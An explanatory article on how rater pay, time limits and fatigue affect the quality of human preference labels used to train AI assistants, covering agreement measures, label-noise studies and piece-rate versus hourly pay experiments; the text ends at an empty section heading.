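# How pay, time pressure and fatigue affect the quality of human preference labels

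## Preference labels and the people paid to produce them

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human opinion. A person reads a prompt and two AI-written answers, then records which answer is better. This record is called a preference label. A rater is a person paid to produce preference labels or similar judgements; job advertisements also use "annotator", "labeller" and "AI trainer". Developers use the labels to train a second model, the reward model, which scores new answers, and then use its scores to train the assistant. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

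The pay rate, time limit per item and shift length set for this work could each change how carefully a rater reads. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list fatigue, boredom and question order among the things that can alter a rater's choices. Experiments on preference raters are scarce, and much of the best evidence comes from other rating work such as exam marking, search relevance and loan review.

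### One comparison from start to finish

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Nvidia, describes a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. The prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots, and two different models each write an answer. In the general-topic part, the conversation so far averages about 2,500 characters and each answer about 1,700. A rater who reads everything therefore reads about 6,000 characters, or roughly a thousand words, before judging the answers.

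Raters work from written guidelines. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes guidelines used for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They define a good answer as helpful, truthful and harmless, and explain how to trade these off. For borderline cases they offer one question: "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". These guidelines governed the final evaluation, where truth and harmlessness usually came first. While collecting training labels, the team had told raters to put helpfulness first, so a careful rater could properly give opposite labels to the same pair at different stages of the project.

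Raters then read the responses and perhaps check them. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had raters write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post, because seeing the post first would have hidden ambiguities in the summary. Nvidia encouraged its raters to search the web for facts and banned them from using language models. Checking is probably the easiest step to skip, since nobody can tell from the label alone whether the rater looked anything up.

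Nvidia's raters chose among six levels, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked that neither answer was valid. They also wrote a reason of 10 to 50 words. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which covers an earlier dataset in the series, used a language model to sort such reasons by topic. Of these, 90.1% mentioned factors close to the dataset's own quality criteria, 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned flattery of the user's views. The paper attributes this pattern to its guidelines, which directed raters to the substance of the answers. But raters with that instruction would tend to write about substance whatever had influenced their choice.

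OpenAI's raters worked on a screen with a Submit button, a Skip button and a running clock. They scored each answer alone from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes-or-no questions about it, then ranked the whole set. A set held four to nine answers, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a similar order of work on a search company's platform, with individual scores before the side-by-side comparison.

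Projects differ in how many labels they collect per comparison and how they combine them. Nvidia collected three to five and averaged the three closest to each other. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one so they could cover more comparisons, even though a majority vote of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. When a comparison has only one label, no other labeler's judgement offsets a careless choice.

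### From label to assistant

The reward model assigns every answer a number. In the usual design the difference between two numbers gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If the reward model scores two answers equally, it gives each a 50% chance of being the rater's choice. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. It is 0.31 if that probability was 73% and 1.31 if it was 27%. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. In the next stage, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the assistant towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

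Raters for InstructGPT ranked answers to about 33,000 training prompts, and the final training stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Any consistent pattern in the labels, good or bad, therefore carries over to answers that no rater saw. The loss also has no term for the time a rater took, so a label rushed in one minute counts as much as one made carefully in ten.

### Who employs raters, and how they earn

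Some raters are ordinary staff. Full-time interns and employees did the rating for *RideWay* (2026), a test of AI agents in ride-hailing, as part of their normal jobs. Other laboratories recruit freelancers themselves or buy labels from a vendor, a company that finds, trains and manages raters. OpenAI did both for InstructGPT, hiring about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. Scale AI and a second vendor, Translated, managed the more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions who worked on Nvidia's 2025 dataset. A vendor may subcontract the staffing or run a platform on which contractors sign up for projects. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as platforms that act as middlemen for AI laboratories.

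Each extra firm puts more distance between the people who wrote the guidelines and the people who apply them. Stiennon and colleagues ran a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes made video calls to individual raters, which would be hard to do with 6,400 raters. The choice of vendor may also affect the labels. In the Nvidia data, Scale AI's raters tended to give firm judgments, while Translated's raters hedged more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors trained their raters differently, but also note that Translated's prompts may have been easier.

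Under a piece rate, a rater earns a fixed sum per completed item, however long it takes. Sacra's *From Scale to Specialist Infrastructure*, which is investor research and not a strong source, describes Scale AI's Remotasks platform this way. Other raters are paid by the hour. Stiennon and colleagues paid an hourly wage "regardless of the number of comparisons completed", and both Mercor's *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide* and DataAnnotation advertise hourly pay. Pay varies widely. ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%* cites figures from the hiring firm Deel that 30% of AI trainers earn $15 to $20 an hour and 6% earn more than $100, although "AI trainer" covers more than comparing answers.

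A task timer limits the time allowed or paid for each item, which changes how hourly pay works. If a rater earns $30 an hour and the timer covers ten minutes, a six-minute comparison earns $3, a ten-minute one earns $5, and a fifteen-minute one also earns $5, or $20 an hour. Running over the limit lowers the rater's hourly earnings, as slow work would under a piece rate, but finishing early does not raise them. Some timers are harsher. One freelancer told Bianet that her client slashed the time per task and that work that ran over the clock went unpaid. Employers can also add bonuses for accuracy or for meeting a throughput target, which is a set number of items per hour or shift.

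For a contractor, access to further work may matter more than any bonus. Stiennon and colleagues paid an hourly wage, but they kept only trainees who met minimum thresholds for speed and for agreement with the researchers, and later fired the lowest performers, so workers were still under pressure to be quick. Bianet's freelancer said that the workforce on her project tripled around the time the timer shrank, so more people competed for each task. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union Communications Workers of America, lists waiting for work, unpaid training time and loss of access to work among these workers' conditions. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 interview study of platform workers in the Global South, who reported that 7.8 of their 22.7 weekly hours were unpaid. At that ratio, an advertised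 hourly rate covers about two thirds of the hours worked.

### Measuring the quality of a label

A gold question is an item with a known answer, mixed in with ordinary items to check the rater. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of AI models as judges, altered existing answers so that they clearly deserved a low score, and removed raters who repeatedly failed to give one. It also compared the raters' scores on 210 items with those of a separate, more expert team. But many comparisons have no known answer, a point that *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI study, makes about pairs of similar outputs. Gold questions therefore tend to be easy, and a rater can pass all of them while guessing on the close calls.

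Inter-rater agreement, which is how often different raters give the same label, needs no answer key. The raters behind InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. That sounds better than it is, because two people tossing coins would agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

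If two raters each choose A half the time, by chance they would both choose A on 25% of items and both choose B on another 25%, for 50% agreement. If they actually agree on 80% of items, they exceed chance by 30 percentage points out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6.

If the raters still agree on 80% of items but each chooses A on 90% of them, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to −0.11, slightly worse than chance. This is more reasonable than it looks, because the raters never agree on a B. For one question in *PairPref* (2026), two raters both gave the same single verdict on all 400 items. Kappa was undefined because, with no exceptions in the set, there was no way to tell whether the raters would agree on them. Studies with skewed labels, such as *Play Favorites*, therefore report the raw percentage as well as kappa.

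A more serious problem with kappa is that it can be high when raters share a careless shortcut. Two raters who always pick the longer answer, without reading either, agree every time and score a perfect 1. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that raters favour what is easy to judge, preferring an assertive answer to a factual one. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) offers suggestive evidence, although its raters scored how similar two answers were, not which was better. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for larger groups, was 0.606 for similarity of form and 0.329 for similarity of meaning. This may be because form is better defined, but raters can also see form at a glance.

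Honest differences of taste lower agreement. Two attentive people can disagree about which of two poems is better, so a low kappa can reflect either taste or inattention. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *HelpSteer2* but, like most dataset builders, filtered out disagreement. Kappa for their helpfulness ratings (a weighted version, which penalises large gaps more) rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791. Clearer guidelines account for some of the rise, but the vendor and the researchers also discarded about half of all ratings, partly because those ratings disagreed with others. The final figure therefore describes the ratings that were kept, not how carefully the raters worked. Filtering can also change the majority label. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict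 on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Self-consistency measures how often a rater gives the same label when an item is repeated, so differences in taste between raters don't affect it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but it suggests that many slight preferences change within days. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which uses a formal model rather than an experiment on raters, finds that repeated items can reveal a rater's commitment better than comparison with experts does, especially where opinion on the items is evenly split. However, self-consistency can't detect a rater who always picks the longer answer.

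That leaves agreement with experts, who are often the researchers themselves. Labelers chose among four options in the early OpenAI study and between two in the later summary project, so the raw figures need correcting for chance before they can be compared. The last column makes this correction, assuming balanced labels. The 60% comes from Kaufmann and colleagues' account of the early study.

| Who agreed with whom | Raw agreement | Chance | Corrected |
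|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*: researchers and raters, on summaries | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Same study: researchers with each other | about 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researchers and raters | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Same study: researchers with each other | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |

The researchers agreed with each other about equally often in both projects, but the raters agreed with the researchers much more often in the second. Stiennon and colleagues had changed the training, the feedback and the way they sent out batches, so it is unclear from the figures which change was responsible. Their researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that at least some disagreement comes from one person missing something the other noticed.

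However, agreement with researchers is not a neutral standard for judging raters. OpenAI used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with its own staff when it selected raters for InstructGPT, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that such screening treats raters as an extension of the designers' judgement. A rater who knows more than the researchers about a subject such as tax law would score lower for correcting them.

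## Random carelessness and shared bias in labels

Collecting more labels cancels out some rating errors but not others. If tired raters press a button at random, they choose each answer about equally often, so with enough labels the careful ratings determine the result. If tired raters all pick the longer answer, collecting more labels from them repeats the same bias. Low pay, short timers and long shifts could produce either kind of error, so knowing that they lower accuracy is not enough to tell whether more labels would help.

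### Two models of a careless rater

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a labeler will prefer one to the other. It treats each label as a noisy reading of the difference in quality between the answers. It allows for disagreement on close calls but has no term for the labeler's effort.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, add effort in two ways. Their attentive-or-random model, which *How Humans Help LLMs* also uses, supposes that a rater judges a given pair properly with some probability and otherwise flips a coin:

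chance of choosing the better answer = attention × careful rate + (1 − attention) × 0.5

Suppose attentive raters choose the better of two answers 90% of the time. A rater who is attentive 80% of the time and otherwise picks at random will choose it 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%, of the time. Most labels still favour the better answer, and would at any level of attention above zero, because random picks pull the figure towards 50% but never past it. Carelessness mainly means that the developer needs more raters for similar accuracy. A majority vote of three fully attentive raters is right 97% of the time on this pair, while a majority vote of five raters at 80% attention is right 96% of the time.

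The effort-as-temperature model multiplies the gap in scores by the rater's effort:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−effort × (score of A − score of B)))

An effort of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and an effort of 0 gives a coin flip. On the 90% pair, half effort cuts the score gap from 2.2 points to 1.1 and the chance of a correct label from 90% to 75%. If every rater worked at half effort, the reward model would learn scores in the right order but with half the spread. A developer who knew this could halve the penalty for moving away from the starting model and get the same assistant as with full-effort labels.

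The two models differ most on obvious pairs. If careful raters get a pair right 99% of the time, half attention lowers that to about 75%, but half effort lowers it only to 91%. Coin flipping therefore fits a rater who clicks through without reading, while reduced effort fits one who skims but still notices glaring differences. Easy gold questions should catch the first kind of rater much sooner than the second.

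Liu and colleagues assume that raters pay the same attention to every pair. This is convenient but probably wrong, since a rater short of time would probably skip the long pairs first. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), which names distraction as one cause of wrong labels, lets the chance of an error depend on the prompt and the two answers.

Random carelessness is also hard to detect when the two answers are close in quality. Suppose 60% of attentive raters and 60% of experts prefer answer A. An attentive rater then agrees with an expert 52% of the time, while someone who picks at random agrees 50% of the time. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculates that, for three of the four public datasets it examined, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 checked labels per rater to tell good work from poor. Bonus contracts built on these models have to rely on this weak signal.

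### When raters share a shortcut

Neither model covers a rater who falls back on a rule, such as picking the longer answer. Suppose the better answer is the shorter one and careful raters choose it 65% of the time. A hurried rater who reads 60% of items carefully and picks the longer answer on the rest will choose the better answer 39% of the time (0.6 × 0.65). If the same rater flipped a coin on the remaining 40% instead, the figure would be 59%.

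This table shows how often a majority vote picks the better answer if every rater behaves in the same way.

| Labels in the vote | Coin flip on 40% of items | Longer answer on 40% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 39% |
| 3 | 63% | 34% |
| 5 | 67% | 30% |
| 101 | 97% | 1% |

More labels help in the random-carelessness column but make things worse in the shared-bias column. Close pairs are the most vulnerable to shared bias. The majority label for this pair becomes wrong once raters use the shortcut on more than 23% of items, while the threshold is 44% for a pair that careful raters get right 90% of the time.

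Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Where the longer answer is better, the shortcut raises the share of correct labels from 65% to 79%. If the longer answer is better in half the pairs in a dataset, average accuracy is 59%, the same as the coin flipper's. Labelers who use the shortcut also agree with each other more often, about 60% of the time compared with 52% for coin flippers. To detect the problem, a developer would have to check accuracy separately for pairs where the longer answer is worse.

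Even that check needs some independent idea of which answer is better. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) extend the Bradley-Terry model with a personal bonus that each rater gives to answers with a particular feature, such as length. They prove that the labels determine the differences between raters' bonuses but not the average bonus. If you add one point to every rater's bonus for length and subtract one point from the true value of length, the model predicts exactly the same labels. So if all raters favour long answers, you can't tell from the labels alone whether length has any merit.

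A company that puts every rater on the same timer has no untimed labels to compare with the timed ones. If half its raters judged the same pairs without a timer, the company could measure how far the timer moved the average label, but it would still have to determine which group was right.

### Working conditions as a source of shared bias

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that the work itself can push many raters in one direction. By a rater's state they mean the person's current emotions, attention and self-regulation. In their model each state has its own Bradley-Terry scores, so the same person may prefer A when rested and B when distressed. The reward model sees only the average over all the states in which people produced labels:

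average preference = ordinary preference + share of labels made in the shifted state × size of the shift

Suppose raters made a fifth of the labels in a state that raises their chance of choosing A by 15 percentage points. A pair that would have split 50–50 then splits 53–47. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of the 53% but doesn't bring it back to 50%.

The reward model would turn a three-point shift into a score advantage of only 0.12, but the final training stage multiplies the odds of producing A over B by exp(0.12 / penalty strength). With a penalty strength of 0.1, the odds would more than triple. The formula describes an ideal optimum, and the shift is an illustrative value that nobody has measured, so the size of the effect in a real assistant is unknown.

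When raters' states, such as fatigue, vary independently around an ordinary one, their effects cancel out in the average. But raters often work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and with the same kind of material, which could keep many of them in a similar state for months. That would shift the average even if each rater judges alone. Correlation between raters also makes the dataset less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 inside each cluster, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

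Their main concern is distress from violent or abusive material, which raters may meet in preference work or carry over from safety labelling. They expect distressed raters to favour answers that validate feelings at once and put off advice. From this they derive five predictions:

- Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their cumulative exposure to disturbing content.
- Trained assistants show this style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on neutral questions.
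- Assistants whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotionally charged prompts and converge on neutral ones.
- On prompts from distressed users, affected assistants offer more validation for each step towards advice or outside help.
- On borderline safety prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected assistants tend to engage supportively and give fewer stock refusals.

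The paper proposes a hypothesis and an audit plan but reports no results. It is dated 30 September 2026, and no later test of the hypothesis has been found. Most of the evidence the paper cites for psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from people comparing answers.

Some of the predictions are also stronger tests than others. Only the one about exposure concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The others could hold simply because a company wanted a warmer assistant, as the paper acknowledges. The paper's planned pilot compares three training stages of Tülu 3, an open model, but GPT-4o rated the newly generated comparisons in that model's preference training. The pilot can therefore check the measuring instrument but not the effect of human raters' working conditions.

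The same arithmetic would apply to fatigue or time pressure if these shift preferences in a consistent direction. Such a shift would be easier to test for than one caused by distress, because a researcher could give the same pairs to rested and tired raters without exposing anyone to disturbing material.

### What random errors do to a reward model

Most experiments on label noise alter some of the labels in an existing dataset and train again. Some studies count every randomly assigned label as noise, while others count only labels that were swapped. If a rater pays attention to 80% of items and guesses on the rest, 20% of the labels are random but only 10% are swapped, because a coin flip gives the original label half the time.

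In the single-author preprint *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped up to half the labels in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs. The reward models were small, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving at about 16% swapped labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. If annotators label each item either attentively or at random, these rates correspond to attention on 67% and 35% of items.

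When 10% of the labels were swapped, the resulting model reversed the verdict of the model trained on the original labels on 11% of held-out pairs. When 30% were swapped, it did so on 20%. These reversals are more worrying than the smaller gap, which isn't harmful in itself, as the half-effort case shows. Some of them may be ordinary variation between training runs.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found a gradual decline. Its reward model's average score on RewardBench, a standard test, fell from 0.843 to 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were random, and to 0.532, close to chance, when all of them were. Scores on safety questions held up well, perhaps because the better answer is clearer on those questions.

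Public preference data probably contain many errors. *How Humans Help LLMs* cites older studies that put the error rate above 20% in many datasets. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that a model disputed, 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a summary dataset. It then trained assistants by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the labels without a separate reward model. Training on the original labels improved the assistant, and training on the corrected labels improved it more. This fits the view that noisy labels remain useful, although the extra gain from the corrected labels could partly reflect the biases of the model that disputed the originals.

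A moderate amount of random error therefore looks tolerable, with two complications. The first is that random errors can turn into a bias. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were swapped. Noise may hide subtle signs of quality, so that the model relies on features that are easier to learn. If so, raters who make random errors could contribute to a reward model that favours long answers, even if they have no such preference themselves.

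Errors are also spread unevenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes disagreement as typically higher on complex or ambiguous prompts. When Wu swapped the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the smaller model reversed 40% of its verdicts, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the labels on the clearest 30%. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas random labeling would have reversed about half, so the result is better evidence about the effect of a shared shortcut on close calls than about the effect of inattention.

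Wu also had the altered reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The benefit over a random choice shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. Even at 50%, the reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving. The reward model trained on the original labels judged the chosen answers, so it shares whatever faults those labels had.

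Written reasons may not expose careless labels either. Wu asked 50 online participants to compare answers and, in four of each person's 20 trials, presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants raised no objection in 91% of these trials, and the reasons they wrote were similar in length and timing to those for their real choices. People can presumably also justify choices they made without much thought.

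### What shared errors do to an assistant

An assistant can end up far more one-sided than its raters. Ferrara and colleagues showed this by adding a signature to every answer in a public dataset, using first names associated with a gender and a race, and simulating 60 raters who tended to favour some names over others. The average bias was strong enough for the favoured name to win about 73% of pairs in which the answers were otherwise equal. An assistant that signed with both kinds of name equally often before DPO training gave the favoured kind a probability of 0.96 afterwards.

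Reward models can also exaggerate patterns in the labels they are trained on. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered answers to amplify one feature at a time, such as by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. The models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of comparisons. The paper traces these preferences to differences between the chosen and rejected answers in the training data.

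Developers can correct for a bias if they name the feature in advance. Ferrara and colleagues' adjusted version of DPO removed 81 to 95% of the planted shift. With labels from 227 real raters, it removed about half of the increase in answer length that ordinary DPO produced. But such a correction may also remove some of what made the answers better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two corrections for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where raters wanted a longer answer. It also argues that correcting one bias can redirect training towards another.

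Finding the affected labels also takes outside information. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, reversed 6.56% of the labels in a training set to favour longer answers, then searched for the labels that most worsened a reward model's performance on a separate check set. Their method outperformed the alternatives they tried, including GPT-4o, but it relied on a check set of 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred answer was both helpful and short. On the original dataset, reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged labels to be wrong. That figure is not an error rate for the whole dataset, because the method picks out suspicious cases.

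It is harder to establish whether real careless raters behave more like coin flippers or like shortcut users. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out inconsistent raters, many majority verdicts on harm changed, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They read this shift as a sign that inconsistent raters err in a particular direction. But random ratings average about 50, so they would pull the ratings of clearly harmless or clearly harmful prompts towards the middle even if the raters shared no bias. When raters compare two answers, coin flips can't change which answer is expected to win the majority. The inconsistent raters may also have held different views about harm from the start, which only an experiment that changes the conditions for the same people could rule out.

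## Piece rates, hourly pay and the level of pay

Raters on a piece rate give up earnings when they spend an extra minute checking a fact before choosing between two answers, because they could have spent that minute on the next item. Under hourly pay, the company pays for the minute. This table shows a rater's hourly earnings under three schemes, each of which pays $20 an hour to someone who takes 15 minutes per comparison.

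| Minutes per comparison | $5 per comparison | $20 an hour | $20 an hour, up to 15 minutes paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | $40 | $20 | $20 |
| 15 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| 20 | $15 | $20 | $15 |
| 30 | $10 | $20 | $10 |

Halving the time per task from 15 minutes to 7.5 doubles a piece-rate rater's hourly earnings but doesn't change an hourly rater's. The cap in the last column works like the task timer described earlier. Slow, careful raters lose as much as they would under a piece rate, but fast raters gain nothing from their speed.

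Under the piece rate, an extra minute of checking costs a rater about 33 cents in lost earnings at the 15-minute pace and about 67 cents at the 7.5-minute pace, so the fastest raters lose the most.

These figures assume that another comparison is always waiting. If the queue is empty, a piece-rate rater loses no pay by taking longer. If many raters share a short queue, a slow rater loses more pay than the table shows, because someone else may take the next item.

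### Paying for quantity when nobody can measure care

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the best-known economic argument against paying for quantity alone. Their formal model has an employer and a worker whose job has several parts, some easier to measure than others. In preference work, software can count finished comparisons, but careful reading leaves little trace. The worker divides attention between the parts to get the most from this sum:

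expected pay − cost of effort − ½ × risk aversion × variance of pay

In the main version of the model, the burden of effort depends only on the total attention the worker gives, so more pay for one part of the job draws some attention away from the others. Suppose a unit of attention earns a rater 10 cents when it goes into speed, while conscience and fear of dismissal make it worth 4 cents when it goes into care. The rater will put it into speed. The company could change this by making care worth more than 10 cents, or by cutting the reward for speed below 4 cents, which would not require measuring care.

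To give raters more reason to take care, a company can pay bonuses for accuracy. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) tested bonuses of this kind in randomised experiments. But when the responses being compared are close in quality, a company may need hundreds of checked labels to tell a good rater from a poor one, so a bonus based on a few dozen depends heavily on luck. Doubling the bonus quadruples the variance it adds to a rater's pay. A rater who dislikes risk will want higher base pay in return, or will leave.

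Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder one part of a job is to measure, the less pay should depend on performance in the parts that compete with it for the worker's effort. A fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can count output perfectly. They point out that a publication might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed salary. They also discuss bonuses for teachers based on test scores, which critics feared would draw effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

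A fixed wage works only if raters will do a reasonable amount of careful work without extra pay for it. If they dislike all effort and nobody checks the results, a fixed wage gives them little reason to do more than show up. Speed and care may also compete less than the model assumes. A tax lawyer can judge two answers about tax faster and better than a layperson, and a rater with something to gain may concentrate harder overall. The model predicts the direction in which stronger pay for quantity shifts attention, but only experiments can measure the size of the shift.

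Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also implies that an employer should group easily measured tasks into one job, with strong incentives, and put the rest into another. For preference labels, one group of raters might earn a piece rate for checking whether each answer follows the requested format, while another group earns hourly pay for judging whether the answers are true.

### The people a piece rate attracts

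Lazear's study of the Safelite Glass Corporation, published in 2000, is the usual evidence in favour of piece rates. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues, summarises the study as finding that the firm became 44% more productive when it moved its windscreen installers from hourly wages to piece rates, and that the workers earned more overall. A company policy discouraged the low-quality work that piece rates might encourage.

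A piece rate can raise output by making the same people work faster, or by changing who wants the job. In the table above, a rater who needs 7.5 minutes per comparison would prefer the piece-rate project, which would pay them $40 an hour, to the hourly one, which pays $20. A rater who needs 30 minutes would earn only $10 an hour at the piece rate and would prefer the hourly wage. The two projects would therefore end up with different raters even if neither rater changed pace.

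This sorting improves quality if fast raters are fast because they know the subject, but lowers it if they are skimming. A windscreen firm can usually tell skilled fast workers from careless ones because badly fitted windscreens leak and customers complain, whereas a careless preference label looks the same as a careful one. The Safelite result is therefore good evidence that piece rates raise output, but weak evidence that they would preserve label quality.

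Sorting also takes time to appear. If a company randomly assigns its existing raters to piece rates or hourly pay and compares their labels a week later, it mostly measures the change in effort, because the slow raters on piece rates may take another few months to leave.

### The case against hourly pay

One weakness of hourly pay is that raters earn as much for idling as for working, whereas a piece rate pays only for finished labels. A piece rate also lets raters choose their own pace, take breaks without asking, and earn more as they get better. The company knows in advance what each label will cost. At $20 an hour, by contrast, a comparison costs $2.50 from a rater who completes eight an hour and $10 from one who completes two.

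An employer who pays by the hour and worries about idling has to watch for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat restrictions as a substitute for incentive pay. They argue that employers should place the tightest limits on what workers do with company time when performance is hard to measure. By that logic, raters paid by the hour should expect more monitoring, such as software that detects when the mouse stops moving, than raters paid by the piece.

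This kind of monitoring detects absence much better than it detects carelessness, since a rater can scroll steadily through two answers without taking in either. Minimum response times have the same problem. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. 41.5% said that when a task had a minimum response time, they spent the spare time on other things.

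Most raters work from home, where an employer has less control over what else they do. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict stronger performance pay for home workers for this reason. Their theory therefore supports conflicting pay schemes for preference labelling, because care is hard to measure, which favours a fixed wage, while the worker is hard to supervise, which favours payment by results. A cap on paid time is a cheap compromise that limits what a company can lose to idling without anyone inspecting the work, but raters who exceed the cap because they check their work are not paid for the extra time.

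### An experiment with pay per item and pay per minute

Mao and colleagues tested these arguments directly in a 2013 experiment on Mechanical Turk. The task came from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers look for planets around distant stars. A planet passing in front of its star dims it slightly, and workers had to draw a box around each of these dips on a graph of the star's brightness. The researchers used 1,000 graphs and added artificial dips to 250 of them, so they knew the right answers.

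Workers were randomly assigned to be paid per graph, per minute or per box drawn. None of the schemes depended on accuracy. A banner at the top of the screen showed each worker the pay scheme and the running total. To keep workers from exploiting the schemes, the task required at least five seconds on each graph and allowed at most eight boxes per graph. Workers lost the task after three minutes without activity.

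In a pilot, the researchers had set the rates so that everyone would earn $4.80 an hour if they worked like the volunteers. Paid workers turned out to be much faster. Those on pay per graph earned about $8 an hour and those on pay per box about $11, and workers compared their earnings on discussion forums. The researchers then cut the two piece rates and ran the experiment again with 356 new workers, who produced these results:

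| | Per graph | Per minute | Per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 3.31 cents | 8 cents | 1.97 cents |
| Average hourly earnings | $5.58 | $4.80 | $4.80 |
| Seconds per graph | 21 | 35 | 28 |
| Boxes that marked a real dip | 66.0% | 71.3% | 63.5% |
| Real dips found | 45.4% | 49.7% | 48.5% |
| Share of time inactive | 9.7% | 14.9% | 10.1% |

Workers paid by the minute took over 60% longer on each graph than workers paid by the graph, and they were more accurate on both measures. They were also idle for more of the time, but this explains only part of the difference in speed. If we subtract the inactive share from each average, workers paid by the minute still spent roughly 29 seconds on a graph, compared with 19 seconds for workers paid by the graph.

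Pay per minute produced more accurate judgements but cost more. At these speeds, a graph cost about 4.6 cents under pay per minute and 3.3 cents under pay per graph, so $100 would buy about 2,200 judgements at the first rate or 3,000 at the second. If the errors under pay per graph were random, an employer might do better to buy the larger number of hasty judgements and combine them.

The pattern of errors makes this less attractive. Workers paid per graph did worst on the hardest graphs, where they missed more dips than the volunteers or the workers paid per box. If fewer than half of hurried workers notice a faint dip, a majority vote will usually miss it too. The same may happen with a subtle factual mistake in an otherwise polished AI answer.

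These figures may not carry over to preference labels. Patience helps in searching a graph but may help less in judging two poems, so the result probably applies best to comparisons where the rater has to find errors. Each graph took about half a minute, while a long comparison can take many minutes. The researchers also stopped every session at one hour or 200 graphs, whereas raters may work for months. Over that time, hourly raters might learn that nobody notices careless work and become more careless, or piece-rate raters might learn which checks they can skip without being caught.

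When asked why they had stopped, many workers said they were worried about the quality of their work, so they were not simply maximising that day's pay. Some wanted to give the researchers good data. Others feared a rejection, which would have lowered their approval rating and shut them out of later tasks. This supports the assumption behind fixed wages that people do some careful work without extra pay for it. But the rating system also gave workers a reason to be careful, and a company that pays by the hour without one might get worse results.

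### What counts as one piece

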